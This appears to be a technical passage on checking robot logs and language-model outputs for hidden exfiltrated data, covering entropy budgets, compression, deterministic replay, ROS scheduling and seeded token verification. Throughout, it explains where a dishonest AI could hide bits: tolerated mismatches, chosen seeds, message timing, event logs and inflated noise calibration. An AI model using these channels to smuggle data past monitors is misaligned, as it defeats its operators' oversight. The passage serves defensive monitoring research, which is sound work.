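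Testing over time is still worthwhile against less careful senders. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found this with language models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Their checker reruns each request with the same seed, the number that fixes the program's pseudo-random choices, and counts the tokens that differ. Small numerical differences between computers make 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differ even on an honest server, so a single mismatch is weak evidence. The checker therefore accumulates evidence across answers, keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%.

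When the sender did not know the seed, the test raised an alarm in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew the seed could hide data only in places where honest mismatches also occur. On one model, the test always detected such a sender at 0.026 bits per token. On another model, where honest mismatches were more varied, it never detected one within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. The test cannot detect a sender who exactly matches the honest rate of whatever the test counts.

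### Measuring leaks in web traffic

Computer scientists have already used outside records to measure the room for hidden data in ordinary web browsing. A web browser sends a lot of data, but most of it follows from what the browser has received. For example, if a page contains a picture, the browser requests it from the address given in the page. In 2008 Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, computed the requests a browser should send, using only earlier requests, the servers' replies and the rules of the web protocol. They then measured the edit distance between the expected request and the real one, which is the size of the list of changes that would turn one into the other.

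The program counted an unchanged browser version only once, and it counted a cookie (a piece of data that a server asks the browser to send back) only if it differed from what the server had supplied. Choosing one of $n$ links on a page conveys $\log_2 n$ bits, so the program counted a click on a page with 64 links as 6 bits, however long the link's address was. If the browser loaded a page's pictures in an unusual order, the program counted the bits that the order could carry.

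Borders and Prakash tested this on six half-hour browsing sessions: web mail, sports news, general news, shopping, social networking and a blog. The count was smaller than the raw traffic by between 94% (web mail, 37,218 bytes instead of 619,661) and 99.7% (the blog, 351 bytes instead of 108,565).

The web mail figure was still far more than the user had contributed. Half of the requests counted for 5 bytes or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to 73 bytes. The cause was scripts (small programs inside a web page) and Flash objects (an older kind of interactive content), many of which belonged to advertisements. They built web addresses while the page was running, so the addresses did not appear in the page's text. The program could not predict them and counted them as possible leaks.

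Borders and Prakash (2009) published further work on the problem in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*. A patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), describes a version that runs the scripts in a simulated browser. The count for the web mail session fell to 3,964 bytes, about a tenth of the earlier figure, although the traffic was practically the same. Across the six sessions, the count was between 0.32% and 1.12% of the raw traffic. The simulated browser did not run Flash objects, which is one reason sports news had the highest figure.

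Even a program that ran the scripts could not predict some of the remaining data. Websites often add a random number or the exact time to an address so that the browser fetches a fresh copy. The user's computer chooses these values, and Borders points out that they would be a good place to hide data. He suggests that scripts get their random numbers from a trusted service, so that the checker would already have them.

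He also suggests letting the user's computer report what happened on it, such as mouse clicks, even though the computer may be compromised. The checker adds the report's size to its count, then uses the report to predict the traffic. A false report makes the prediction worse and raises the count, so a compromised computer gains nothing by sending one. A robot could likewise report that it had recalibrated a joint, and the checker would accept that explanation only if it shortened the total description of the log.

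Borders ran the count on the suspect traffic itself, which is the important difference from the engineer's honest week. In a demonstration, he added a 100-kilobyte leak to a day of normal browsing. The leak was barely visible in the raw traffic but stood out clearly in the count.

### Estimating the residual by compression

The same approach works for a robot log, with a compression program in place of the edit distance. The compressor and the decompressor both have the record, and the decompressor must restore the log exactly. The size of the compressed file is then an estimate of the residual.

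The compressor needs a model that gives a probability $q(y|r)$ for each possible reading $y$ when the record shows $r$. An ideal compressor encodes the reading in $-\log_2 q(y|r)$ bits. With the correct bell curve for the invented arm, a reading that matches the record takes 3.6 bits, one two standard deviations away takes 6.5, and one three away takes 10.1. Honest readings average 4.37 bits, which is the honest entropy.

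If the model is wrong, the average rises. Write $p$ for the true probabilities of honest readings. The average length is then

$$L = H(Y|R) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is positive unless the model is perfect. A poor model therefore overstates the residual. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 0.010 degree instead of 0.005, it adds 0.46 bits a reading. If the cameras read 0.010 degree too high and the model does not correct for it, it adds 2.9 bits, and the apparent residual grows from 2,620 to about 4,350 bits a second. Nothing about the robot has changed in either case.

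General-purpose compressors have this weakness because they look mainly for repeated strings. Borders gave the common program gzip all the earlier requests and replies, and tested it on 30 days of browsing by ten people. Gzip reduced the average request from 980 bytes to 132, while the program designed for web pages reduced it to 15.8. Compressing a robot log together with raw video would probably work even less well, since a joint angle does not appear as a string of digits in the footage, and the checker first has to turn the pixels into angles.

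Other ways of estimating entropy can dangerously underestimate it. A histogram of 16 readings cannot show more than 4 bits of entropy, even if the true figure is 20. A compressor that can restore the log avoids this error, as long as its program contains no information copied from that log.

To limit how much a dishonest robot can hide, the checker has to set a budget of $b$ bits and reject any log that compresses to more than that, because the average compressed size of honest logs describes only honest robots. Every accepted log then has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$ under the model. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most $2^b$ logs can pass, and the software can hide at most $b$ bits. Rinberg and colleagues use the same counting argument to prove one of their limits.

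Suppose the checker gives the arm a budget of 4.40 bits a reading, averaged over each minute. An honest robot's average over a minute's 36,000 readings will typically differ from 4.37 by only 0.005 bits. Honest logs would therefore almost never exceed the budget, and the limit would be 2,640 bits a second, very close to the honest entropy. A stray reading would use up more of the budget. This calculation again assumes independent errors and an accurate bell curve. With a poor model, honest logs need a larger budget, which gives a dishonest robot more room to hide data.

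### What has to be true for the limit to hold

The independence of errors over time affects the honest entropy but not the limit from the accepted set. That limit depends on other premises:

- The record is independent of the AI. Otherwise the checker may treat a hidden message as confirmed data.
- The checker examines the log before it leaves. If it does so afterwards, a robot that doesn't mind being caught can send 12,000 bits in its last second, which is plenty for a password. Checking only a sample of the log leaves the rest unlimited, and Rinberg and colleagues therefore require that an attacker can neither predict nor influence which messages the checker picks.
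- The accepted set counts every difference that a reader could notice. If the file format allows two spellings of the same number, such as 12.5 and 12.50, the choice between them adds 600 bits a second. The moment at which a message leaves can also carry data. In Borders's blog session, timing accounted for 118 of the 262 bytes that remained.
- The log is the only way out. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker has no side channels, such as variations in power use. A robot with a hidden radio could ignore the log altogether.
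- The robots that supplied the figures for honest noise were really honest, and conditions have not changed since. A robot that added noise during those measurements could persuade the operator to double the band, which would raise the limit to about 3,560 bits a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a change in the server's software or its typical requests may require new measurements, and a new gripper or a warmer hall could do the same for the arm.
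- The operator keeps the band fixed when false alarms become a nuisance. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, point out that detectors designed for bell-curve noise can raise far more false alarms than expected when the real noise has another shape. They propose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate for a whole family of noise shapes, but a more tolerant threshold also gives an undetected attacker more freedom.
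- The AI cannot alter the checker. If it can, the accepted set may contain any log at all. Rinberg and colleagues note that a checking server does not have to be as fast as the server it checks, so an operator can afford to keep it almost completely disconnected.

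## Replaying the robot's software from recorded inputs

With deterministic replay, the checker can test what the robot's software computed as well as how the arm moved. The checker runs a trusted copy of the robot's program on the inputs the robot received, then compares the results with what the robot sent. If a logged command follows from the program and its inputs, the checker can reproduce it exactly.

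### How a replay works

A processor that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments will go through the same steps. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a Mozilla debugging tool that relies on this. rr records whatever crosses the boundary between the program and its surroundings, plus the few things inside the program that could turn out differently on a second run. It reproduces everything else by running the program's instructions again.

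*ExecRecorder* (de Oliveira, Crandall and colleagues, 2006) does the same for an entire computer by running it as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The system first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the memory, processor registers and disk. It then records each event that the saved state does not determine. These are mainly outside data, such as keystrokes, network messages and clock readings, and interrupts, which are device signals that make the processor pause its current work to handle the device. For a replay, the system restores the checkpoint, ignores the real devices and injects each recorded event at the point in execution where it originally occurred. A checker then compares the outputs.

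The replay must inject each event at the same instruction as in the original run. Clock time is too imprecise for this because the number of instructions a processor executes per microsecond varies. ExecRecorder therefore records how many instructions the processor has executed since the last event. It does not record data the program reads from disk, since the replay can reconstruct it from the checkpoint and the program's own changes. Recording slowed the virtual machine by less than 4% on average and used about 5.4 gigabytes of storage an hour.

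ExecRecorder handles only one processor. When several processor cores share a memory, the result can depend on which core reaches a memory cell first, and *HyCoR* (2021) calls the overhead of recording every such race prohibitive without special hardware. A program can be divided into threads that run alongside each other. The rr tool avoids the races by running only one thread at a time and recording the switches between them. Most of O'Callahan and colleagues' test programs took less than twice as long as usual to record, but a software build that normally used many cores took almost eight times as long. Such slowdowns may make a robot miss its deadlines. The invented arm logs its joints every 10 milliseconds. If its control program needs 6 milliseconds for each round, even the 1.79-fold slowdown that O'Callahan and colleagues measured on a JavaScript benchmark would stretch each round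 to about 10.7 milliseconds, and the program would miss every deadline.

Playing back a recording is much easier, but it recomputes nothing. If the checker played back the robot's logged messages, any hidden bits would reappear and match the log perfectly. Some tools combine playback with recomputation. ROS's *replay_testing*, a package for robot developers, feeds data recorded on a robot into live programs on a desktop computer. Those programs compute new results, but everything before them is only played back. A checker has to know which results were recomputed, because only those results test the log.

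### Comparing the replay with what the robot sent

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) uses replay to catch cheating in the online shooting game Counterstrike. Each player runs the game in a virtual machine that records all network messages and unpredictable events. Every outgoing message carries a signed hash of the recording so far, so the player cannot rewrite the recording later. Another player can then replay the recording on a trusted copy of the game and check whether it sends the same messages. A player who fires more shots than the game allows will fail this test, because no run of the genuine game produces those messages.

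The replay would have exposed all 26 cheats that Haeberlen and colleagues downloaded from internet forums, but it would have caught 22 of them only because they had to be installed inside the virtual machine. An aiming aid could instead run on separate equipment and send false mouse movements to the game. The genuine game would respond to those movements in the same way, so the replay would match. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that an audit cannot verify inputs that do not come over the network, and that it accepts any behaviour that some set of inputs could have caused.

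Nearly all of a robot's inputs are of this kind, since they come from its own cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors. If the robot supplied the inputs for its own replay, the checker would accept every log that the genuine program could produce from any possible inputs. The checker therefore has to take the inputs from the independent record. In the invented hall, the sealed input recorder provides that record.

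Replay can then check even joint angles more tightly than the ceiling cameras can, if the recorder taps the cable that carries the raw signals from the joint sensors to the robot's computer. Those signals already include the electrical noise, so the checker can reproduce it, and only one of the 31 readings that the tolerance band allowed remains possible. This works only if the AI cannot alter the sensors. If it can change a joint sensor's firmware, the recorder will store whatever the AI put into the signal, and the cameras' limit of 2,970 bits a second still applies.

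A perfect match proves that the robot ran the approved program, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved version copies a password into the last digits of the log, the trusted copy will too. The limit from the previous section includes this leak in the record's share, $I(S;R)$, because the password is among the recorded inputs. Comparing outputs does not measure that share.

### Changing the secret and replaying again

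A different use of replay can detect such a leak. *Putting Trojans on the Horns of a Dilemma* (Crandall, Brevik and colleagues, 2009) considers a cash machine infected with a Trojan, a harmful program hidden in apparently ordinary software. The Trojan is designed to pass on a customer's card number, which is about 53 bits long. The checker records one transaction and replays it many times, changing only the card number, so any change in the output must come from that number. The checker does not need to understand the Trojan's code, because it only counts the different outputs. Four different outputs can reveal at most 2 bits of the card number.

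They tested this on a complete Linux system, using ExecRecorder for the replays. The secret was ten random letters, which passed through the system's drivers to a program that encrypted them with a random key. The output was a hash of everything the transaction had altered on the hard disk. The rule allowed at most 2 bits of the secret to reach the disk.

When nothing leaked, ten replays with ten different secrets gave the same output. The random key made no difference because each replay repeated the events the computer had used to generate it. Crandall and colleagues then wrote 2 bits of the secret directly to the disk. After 38 replays they had seen only four outputs, which gave them 99.8% confidence that the system had kept to the limit. When they leaked 3 bits, a fifth output appeared after five replays and revealed the violation. That was slightly lucky, because finding five different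 outputs among eight equally likely ones takes about seven replays on average.

The confidence figure comes from asking how easily a fifth output could have stayed hidden. If there were five equally likely outputs, the chance that 38 replays would miss at least one of them is about

$$5 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{38} \approx 0.001.$$

The number of replays needed grows quickly with the size of the permitted leak. For 99.9% confidence, Crandall and colleagues need 11 replays to confirm that nothing leaks, 39 for a limit of 2 bits and 338 for a limit of 5 bits. By the same reasoning, a limit of 20 bits would take about 22 million. Counting outputs is therefore practical for showing that a secret has almost no effect on a log, but not for measuring a large leak. The replays are independent, so a checker with many processor cores can run them in parallel.

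The calculation assumes that all outputs are equally likely, but a Trojan might be designed so that they aren't. It could behave correctly for 99% of card numbers and leak the whole number for the other 1%. Such a Trojan would have roughly a 90% chance of passing 11 replays undetected, but it would leak only about half a bit per transaction on average. The dilemma in the title is that a Trojan that leaks more often is more likely to be caught. If the checker tests every transaction, a Trojan with a 10% chance of being caught each time would leak only about 5 bits on average before an alarm. With 161 replays, the average leak per transaction falls to 0.035 bits. These are averages, so an unlucky customer could still lose a whole card number.

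On a robot, the method works better for some secrets than for others. The checker can easily swap a stored password for another, and the arm's movements and log should stay exactly the same. A floor plan is harder to replace, because the hall appears in every camera image and even a robot working as intended has to steer around its pillars. Crandall and colleagues also note that some programs legitimately behave differently for different secrets, for instance when the secret is the name of a file to open, and the recorded events then no longer fit. With a robot, this happens as soon as a changed secret changes a movement, because the recorded images still show the arm where it originally went. The checker then knows that the secret affects the movement, but would need a simulated environment to continue the replay.

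### Secrets hidden in the event log

Crandall and colleagues warn that their method can miss a leak that passes through the log of unpredictable events. In their example, a Trojan lets one bit of the card number decide whether the disk has to fetch data from nearby or from far away. The far request takes longer, and the log records the delay. Every replay repeats that delay, whatever card number the checker has put in. If the output depends on the delay, it reveals the original bit in every replay, so the checker sees the same output for every card number and concludes that nothing leaked.

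The inequality from the previous section describes this exactly, with the event log $L$ in place of the independent record:

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;L) + H(Y|L).$$

All the replays use the same $L$, so counting their outputs measures only the last term. It misses $I(S;L)$, the information that the event log itself reveals about the secret.

Such a log could hide a lot of data. ExecRecorder's 5.4 gigabytes an hour amount to about 12 million bits a second, a thousand times as much as the invented arm's log. If the robot's own software wrote the event log, the checker would be verifying a small file against a large one from the same untrusted source. Even a few entries would be enough to hide data. Suppose the robot reported when each of its 100 sets of readings a second arrived, and could choose any microsecond within a range of one millisecond. Each choice could carry $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.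 If the robot log contained the same times, the replay would reproduce them perfectly and the checker would miss 1,000 hidden bits a second.

The sealed recorder solves this problem for inputs from outside the robot's computer, but it cannot record events inside the computer, such as switches between threads. A virtual machine running beneath the robot's software could record those, provided the AI could not access it. The rr tool would be a poor choice for this because O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the programs they record are not malicious. They mention that a program that knew how rr works could use it to escape from its sandbox, the restricted area in which it is supposed to run.

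Even an accurate recording does not remove the problem completely. In the disk example, the recorded delay was real, but the Trojan had caused it. Crandall and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if a replay with a different secret would change events that have no good reason to depend on the secret. It is safer to design the robot's software so that its results do not depend on internal timing, though most robot software is not built this way. With such a design, the recorder only has to store the inputs from outside.

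### Why robot programs rarely repeat themselves

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework whose current version is ROS 2. A ROS program consists of separate parts called nodes, which may run on different computers. A camera node might publish images on a named channel, called a topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. When a message arrives, the subscriber runs a function called a callback to process it. This design makes nodes easy to add or replace, but the order in which callbacks run depends on how long each computation takes and how fast messages travel.

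A small delay can change a robot's behaviour. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest objects that another node has found in the camera images. If that node is slightly slow, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds is based on the second image instead of the third. The same program can correctly produce either command from the same images. A checker without a record of which image the planner used has to accept both, so a dishonest robot could encode up to 50 bits a second in its choice of commands.

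*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the order of messages changes. In a small test program, two messages took separate routes to the same node, with random computing times on the way. The node processed the message from one particular route first in 49.0% of cases. In a benchmark modelled on the self-driving software Autoware, the planner receives data from six other nodes, which form 15 pairs. For 12 pairs, the share of cases in which one node's data came before the other's shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely. Timers also make the order vary, because two timers with the same period start whenever their nodes finish loading.

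A subscriber can also miss messages. It holds incoming messages in a queue of limited length, and if it falls behind, the queue drops some before they reach its callback. ROS can record the traffic on its topics in a file called a bag, but the bag includes the dropped messages. During playback the subscriber may receive all of them and end up in a different state than in the original run.

*Deterministic Replay and Debugging for Robotic Systems* (Sakib, Kim and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with RoboDbg, a tool that records at the subscriber. It stores only the messages that the subscriber processed, with their times, and the results of the subscriber's requests to the operating system. During replay, it puts the messages directly into the callback queue at the recorded times. In a preliminary evaluation against the standard ROS player, RoboDbg replayed nodes with an average accuracy of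 95%.

That is useful for finding a bug but leaves a lot of room for hidden data. If 5% of the invented arm's 600 readings a second failed to match and the checker let them pass, the software could hide data in 30 readings of 20 bits each. The choice of which 30 to fill could carry more data, for a total of about 770 bits a second. Recording at the subscriber also makes the checker rely on the software under suspicion, because the recorder runs next to it and only that software can report which messages it dropped. If the AI could decide whether to drop each of 100 messages a second, the list of dropped messages could carry up to 100 bits a second into the replay.

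### Making ROS programs repeatable

Several groups have recently tried to make ROS 2 programs give the same results every time without recording the order of events. The simplest way is to run everything in a single queue. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann et al., 2026) puts all the nodes into one process with one thread and a simulated clock. The clock advances only when every ready callback has finished, so a slow computation cannot change the order.

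One test used a program in which each callback scrambled its node's stored state in a way that depended on the exact order and time of the callbacks. The callbacks also paused for random periods of up to 20 milliseconds. After 100 runs on each of six processor models, all 600 final states were identical to the last bit. A second program, which works out a vehicle's position from laser scans, also gave identical results on every processor. Under ordinary ROS 2, the second program's results varied between runs on some machines, and it failed altogether on the slowest one.

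The drawback is that the nodes cannot communicate with anything outside the process, and one callback that waits for a reply stops everything. Sagmeister and colleagues intend the system for simulation and testing, not for robots at work. A checker could use it to get the same result every time, but if the robot ran under ordinary ROS 2, that result may differ from what the robot did, because the robot and the replay have to follow the same execution rules to match.

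Teper and colleagues' method can run on the robot. Their tool converts a ROS 2 program so that Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs, controls when each callback runs, without changing the callbacks themselves. Each event gets a logical time based on the program's structure rather than the computer's clock. Events run in order of logical time, and a fixed rule breaks ties within a node. In 20 one-minute runs of the Autoware benchmark, the order never changed.

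The converted program averaged about 101 milliseconds to turn a laser scan into a control signal in every run. Under ordinary ROS 2, once the program had settled down, the average ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds depending on the run. In the worst case, both versions took about 102 milliseconds. A joint turning at 90 degrees a second moves about 9 degrees in 101 milliseconds, so the delay could matter to a fast robot. Most of the converted program's delay came from two timers that fired at the same logical moment, which made each scan wait a full cycle for the planner. Developers may be able to avoid much of it by setting a different offset between the timers.

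Some ROS features cannot be made repeatable in this way. If two nodes publish on the same topic, no rule determines which node's message the subscriber handles first. Teper and colleagues also exclude callbacks that stop to wait for an answer, and programs whose structure changes while they run. Their tool does not convert programs with any of these features, but it identifies the code responsible. An operator who wants an exact replay may therefore have to rewrite some of the robot's software first.

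Huang and colleagues go further and fix when data moves. Each callback reads its inputs at a set time and releases its outputs after a set delay, however quickly it finishes. If it has nothing to send, it releases an empty record, so even the absence of a message follows the schedule. They prove that the program's behaviour depends only on its inputs, code, starting state and the chosen schedule, not on the computer's speed. In the planner example, the command at a given moment would always use the same image, so the choice that accounted for 50 bits a second would disappear.

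The fixed schedule also makes replay fast, because it shows in advance which computations depend on each other, so the checker can run the others in parallel. Huang and colleagues simulated 64 vehicles with a total of 1,600 nodes. Computing ten seconds of operation took 228 seconds one step at a time and one second on 256 processor cores. So far this is a simulator, and they say the remaining step is to generate code that behaves the same way on a real robot. A real robot could also miss its schedule, either because a computation takes too long or because someone programmed it to, so the checker would have to treat every missed deadline as something it cannot reproduce.

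The proof also assumes that each callback always gives the same outputs for the same inputs and stored state. Ordinary control code can meet this condition, but a neural network running on a graphics processor may not.

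## Replaying the neural network that chose the actions

A robot's policy, the program that turns its observations into actions, is now often a neural network running on a graphics processor. If the checker could rerun that network and get exactly the same actions, it could verify the commands in the log as strictly as the output of ordinary code. In practice, the rerun often produces slightly different actions, and a dishonest robot can hide data in any difference that the checker tolerates. Several groups have measured how much data can be hidden this way in the output of language models, and their methods are a natural starting point for robots.

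### Fixing the random choices

A neural network computes its output from its inputs and its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model outputs a score for every possible token, and the server picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. One common way to do this, the Gumbel-max method, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same weights, inputs and seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

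Suppose "left" scores 5.00 and "right" scores 4.10, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.40 and 1.25. The totals are 5.40 and 5.35, so the server has to pick "left". A checker without the seed would have to accept either word, because an honest server would pick "right" in 29% of draws. A dishonest server could then use the choice to send one bit.

The seed has to come from outside the robot's software. If the software could try 1,000 seeds and choose one based on its output, it could hide up to about 10 bits of information in that output, and a replay with the reported seed would still match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted generator supplies the seed and that the attacker cannot keep restarting until a convenient draw appears. For extra protection, they suggest deriving each token's random numbers from the seed, a secret key and all the text so far.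 If a trusted system holds the key, the server cannot work out future draws.

### Why two runs of the same network differ

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. They use bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. The true sum is 1.0043, but the format gives

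$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1, \qquad (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078125.$$

In the first sum, each small number is less than half a step, so rounding removes both of them. In the second, they add up to just over half a step, so the total rounds to the next value. A more precise 32-bit format gives the same answer in both orders here, but with other numbers the order can still change the answer.

A neural network adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable finishing times of processor cores are not the main reason the order of these additions varies in language models, though many people assume they are. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave bit-for-bit identical results.

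The main cause is that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 and combine them at the end. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests again, but a single user cannot see the other requests, so the results seem to vary at random.

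Thinking Machines Lab asked a large language model the same question 1,000 times, with random choice switched off so that it always picked the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, which gave the physicist Richard Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test, the rewritten software took 55 seconds to handle a set of requests that normally took 26, though some improvements cut this to 42. The rewrite is needed even when the seed is fixed, because a seed determines the random choices but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

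Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, again with the random choice switched off. In bfloat16, one model's score on a mathematics competition varied between combinations with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The outputs start to differ when two possible next words have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points in another. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on that competition and almost disappeared on the other tests.

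### Checking each step from the recorded history

A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so a single different token affects everything after it. If the server wrote "the cat sat on" and the replay continued with "the cat sat beside", comparing the rest of the two texts would be pointless. The checker therefore feeds the model the recorded tokens up to each position and computes which token should come next. A rounding difference at token 103 then causes one mismatch, and the remaining 900 tokens can still be compared. This is a form of re-anchored replay, in which the checker returns to the recorded state at short intervals so that errors cannot build up.

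This method is also faster, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all the positions in parallel, whereas a server has to write its answer one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. A dishonest server can exploit a tolerated mismatch to steer the later text. But at every later position it can still choose only among the tokens that the checker accepts there, so adding up its freedom of choice at each position still accounts for everything it can hide.

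When the tokens differ, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the recorded token's total falls below the total of the token the checker chose. In the earlier example, "right" would trail by 0.05, which a rounding difference could explain. A gap of 5 would be much harder to explain that way.

The tests used about a million tokens for each set-up. With the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 99.9% of tokens matched when the server and checker used the same type of processor and the same software. This fell to 97% with a different type of processor and to 95% with a different software package. The method also detected when a server had secretly replaced the model with a cheaper 4-bit version, almost without error after 300 tokens.

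A high rate of matching tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because most words in a text are easy to predict. When the server used the wrong seed, 85% of that model's tokens still matched. But a checker that ignored the seed would be easier to deceive. One test of this kind measures only how probable the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by slightly reducing the randomness of an altered model's choices, but the test that used the seed still detected the alteration.

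### What a dishonest server can still hide

Rinberg and colleagues apply this kind of replay to the theft of model weights. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a server running a valuable language model wants to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary answers. An outside accomplice poses as a customer, chooses the questions and receives the answers. A trusted logger records every question, answer and seed, and no answer may leave without a matching question. An isolated server then replays a random sample of the logged exchanges.

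Besides an unpredictable sample and no side channels, the guarantee requires a complete log that nobody can alter, a checking server that is uncompromised and doesn't leak, and seeds the attacker can't control. Rinberg and colleagues let outside customers choose the seeds in their main description of the threat, but forbid this in their detailed list of assumptions. The stricter version is the one to follow.

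The scheme also does not cover a model that leaks secrets as part of its intended behaviour. This gap is more serious for a robot, because the policy itself may be the AI with an unwanted aim. As with ordinary code, the trusted copy would reproduce any message hidden in the policy's actions. Replay therefore limits what the software around the network can add to the log, but not what the network puts into its actions.

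To decide which tokens to accept, the checker estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce a given token $t$ with the known seed:

$$P_{\text{seed}}(t) = \Pr[\text{an honest run with this seed outputs } t].$$

Only the rounding errors remain uncertain. The method models them as small, normally distributed errors in the scores and calculates how often $t$ would have the highest score. If the error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, "right" would overtake "left" in about 24% of runs. A word trailing by 0.5 would almost never do so. With a threshold of 1%, the accepted set would contain the first two words, and a dishonest server could hide one bit in the choice between them.

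The main theorem applies the counting argument to a whole answer. Suppose an answer has $\ell$ tokens and the checker accepts it only if its likelihood is at least $2^{-\ell\tau}$, so that no more than $2^{\ell\tau}$ answers can pass. An attacker trying to deliver $n$ random bits can therefore improve on blind guessing by at most

$$\frac{2^{\ell\tau}-1}{2^n}.$$

With 100 tokens and $\tau = 0.1$ bits per token, at most 1,024 answers pass. The chance of delivering a 20-bit secret intact is then about one in 1,000, even if the accomplice knows the seed. The theorem's formula for the false-alarm rate gives more than 100% at any useful threshold, so only measurements can show how often honest answers would fail.

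A tighter limit is possible if the accomplice does not know the seed. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. Treating each of these positions as a choice between two tokens gives a limit slightly above 0.02 bits per token, provided the server has no time to search for answers with unusually many of them. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified model and note that an attacker might find questions that produce more such positions.

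The measurements used 500 prompts from real conversations and four models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. The likelihood score gave about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens the worst possible score, so a second test used each token's rank before the random numbers were added. A low-likelihood token ranked in the top eight counted as "suspicious" and added 3 bits to the limit. A low-likelihood token ranked below that counted as "dangerous" and added about 16 bits, the same as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

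The limit quoted earlier for Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, comes from this combined test and corresponds to about 0.08 bits per token. The false-alarm rate behind it is uncertain because the abstract gives a rate below $10^{-2}$, or one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent, or one in 10,000. The paper shows these results only as curves, so there is no table to check the rate against. If the same test ran on the invented arm's 600 values a second, the higher rate would mean six false alarms a second and the lower rate one every 17 seconds.

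### Adding up evidence across answers

Even one false alarm in 10,000 tokens is too many for a system that raises an alarm at the first bad token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues worked with series of 250 answers, which contained about 70,000 tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so an honest series would produce about seven false alarms at that rate. When they built such an alarm from Rinberg and colleagues' "dangerous" category, it went off in at least 98% of honest series for every model. It also missed every series from a dishonest server that did not know the seed, because that server used only highly ranked tokens, which the rule classed as "suspicious" rather than "dangerous". Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to combine the scores of individual tokens, so this result is evidence against one simple way of using their test, not against their limit on hidden bits.

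The alternative has to tolerate many mismatches even when the rerun is honest. Few tokens differed in honest reruns, but 41% to 87% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one difference. In the closest ties between tokens, 10% to 40% differed, but fewer than 0.1% did where one token was clearly ahead. A mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is therefore much stronger evidence of dishonesty than one at a close tie.

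The test works as follows:

1. The checker replays an answer and notes each mismatch, together with the lead that the winning token had over the runner-up.
2. It asks seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. The mildest is whether there was any mismatch at all. The others ask whether there was a mismatch despite a lead of at least a certain size, with a larger lead each time.
3. It compares the results with an honest server's. Beforehand, 125 trusted answers served to choose the sizes of the leads, and another 125 showed how often an honest server gets a "yes" to each question. The checker uses a cautious upper estimate of each rate.
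4. For each question, it keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after a "yes" and falls or stays the same after a "no".
5. It averages the seven scores after every answer and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

Each score works like a gambler's money in a game that an honest server cannot win on average. Let $q$ be the honest rate of "yes", and let $A$ be 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". After each answer, the checker multiplies the score by

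$$1 + \lambda(A - q),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The checker sets $\lambda$ from earlier answers only, and leaves it at zero unless "yes" has been coming up more often than $q$. With $q = 0.1$ and the largest permitted bet, $\lambda = 5$, a "yes" multiplies the score by 5.5 and a "no" halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the score has no tendency to grow.

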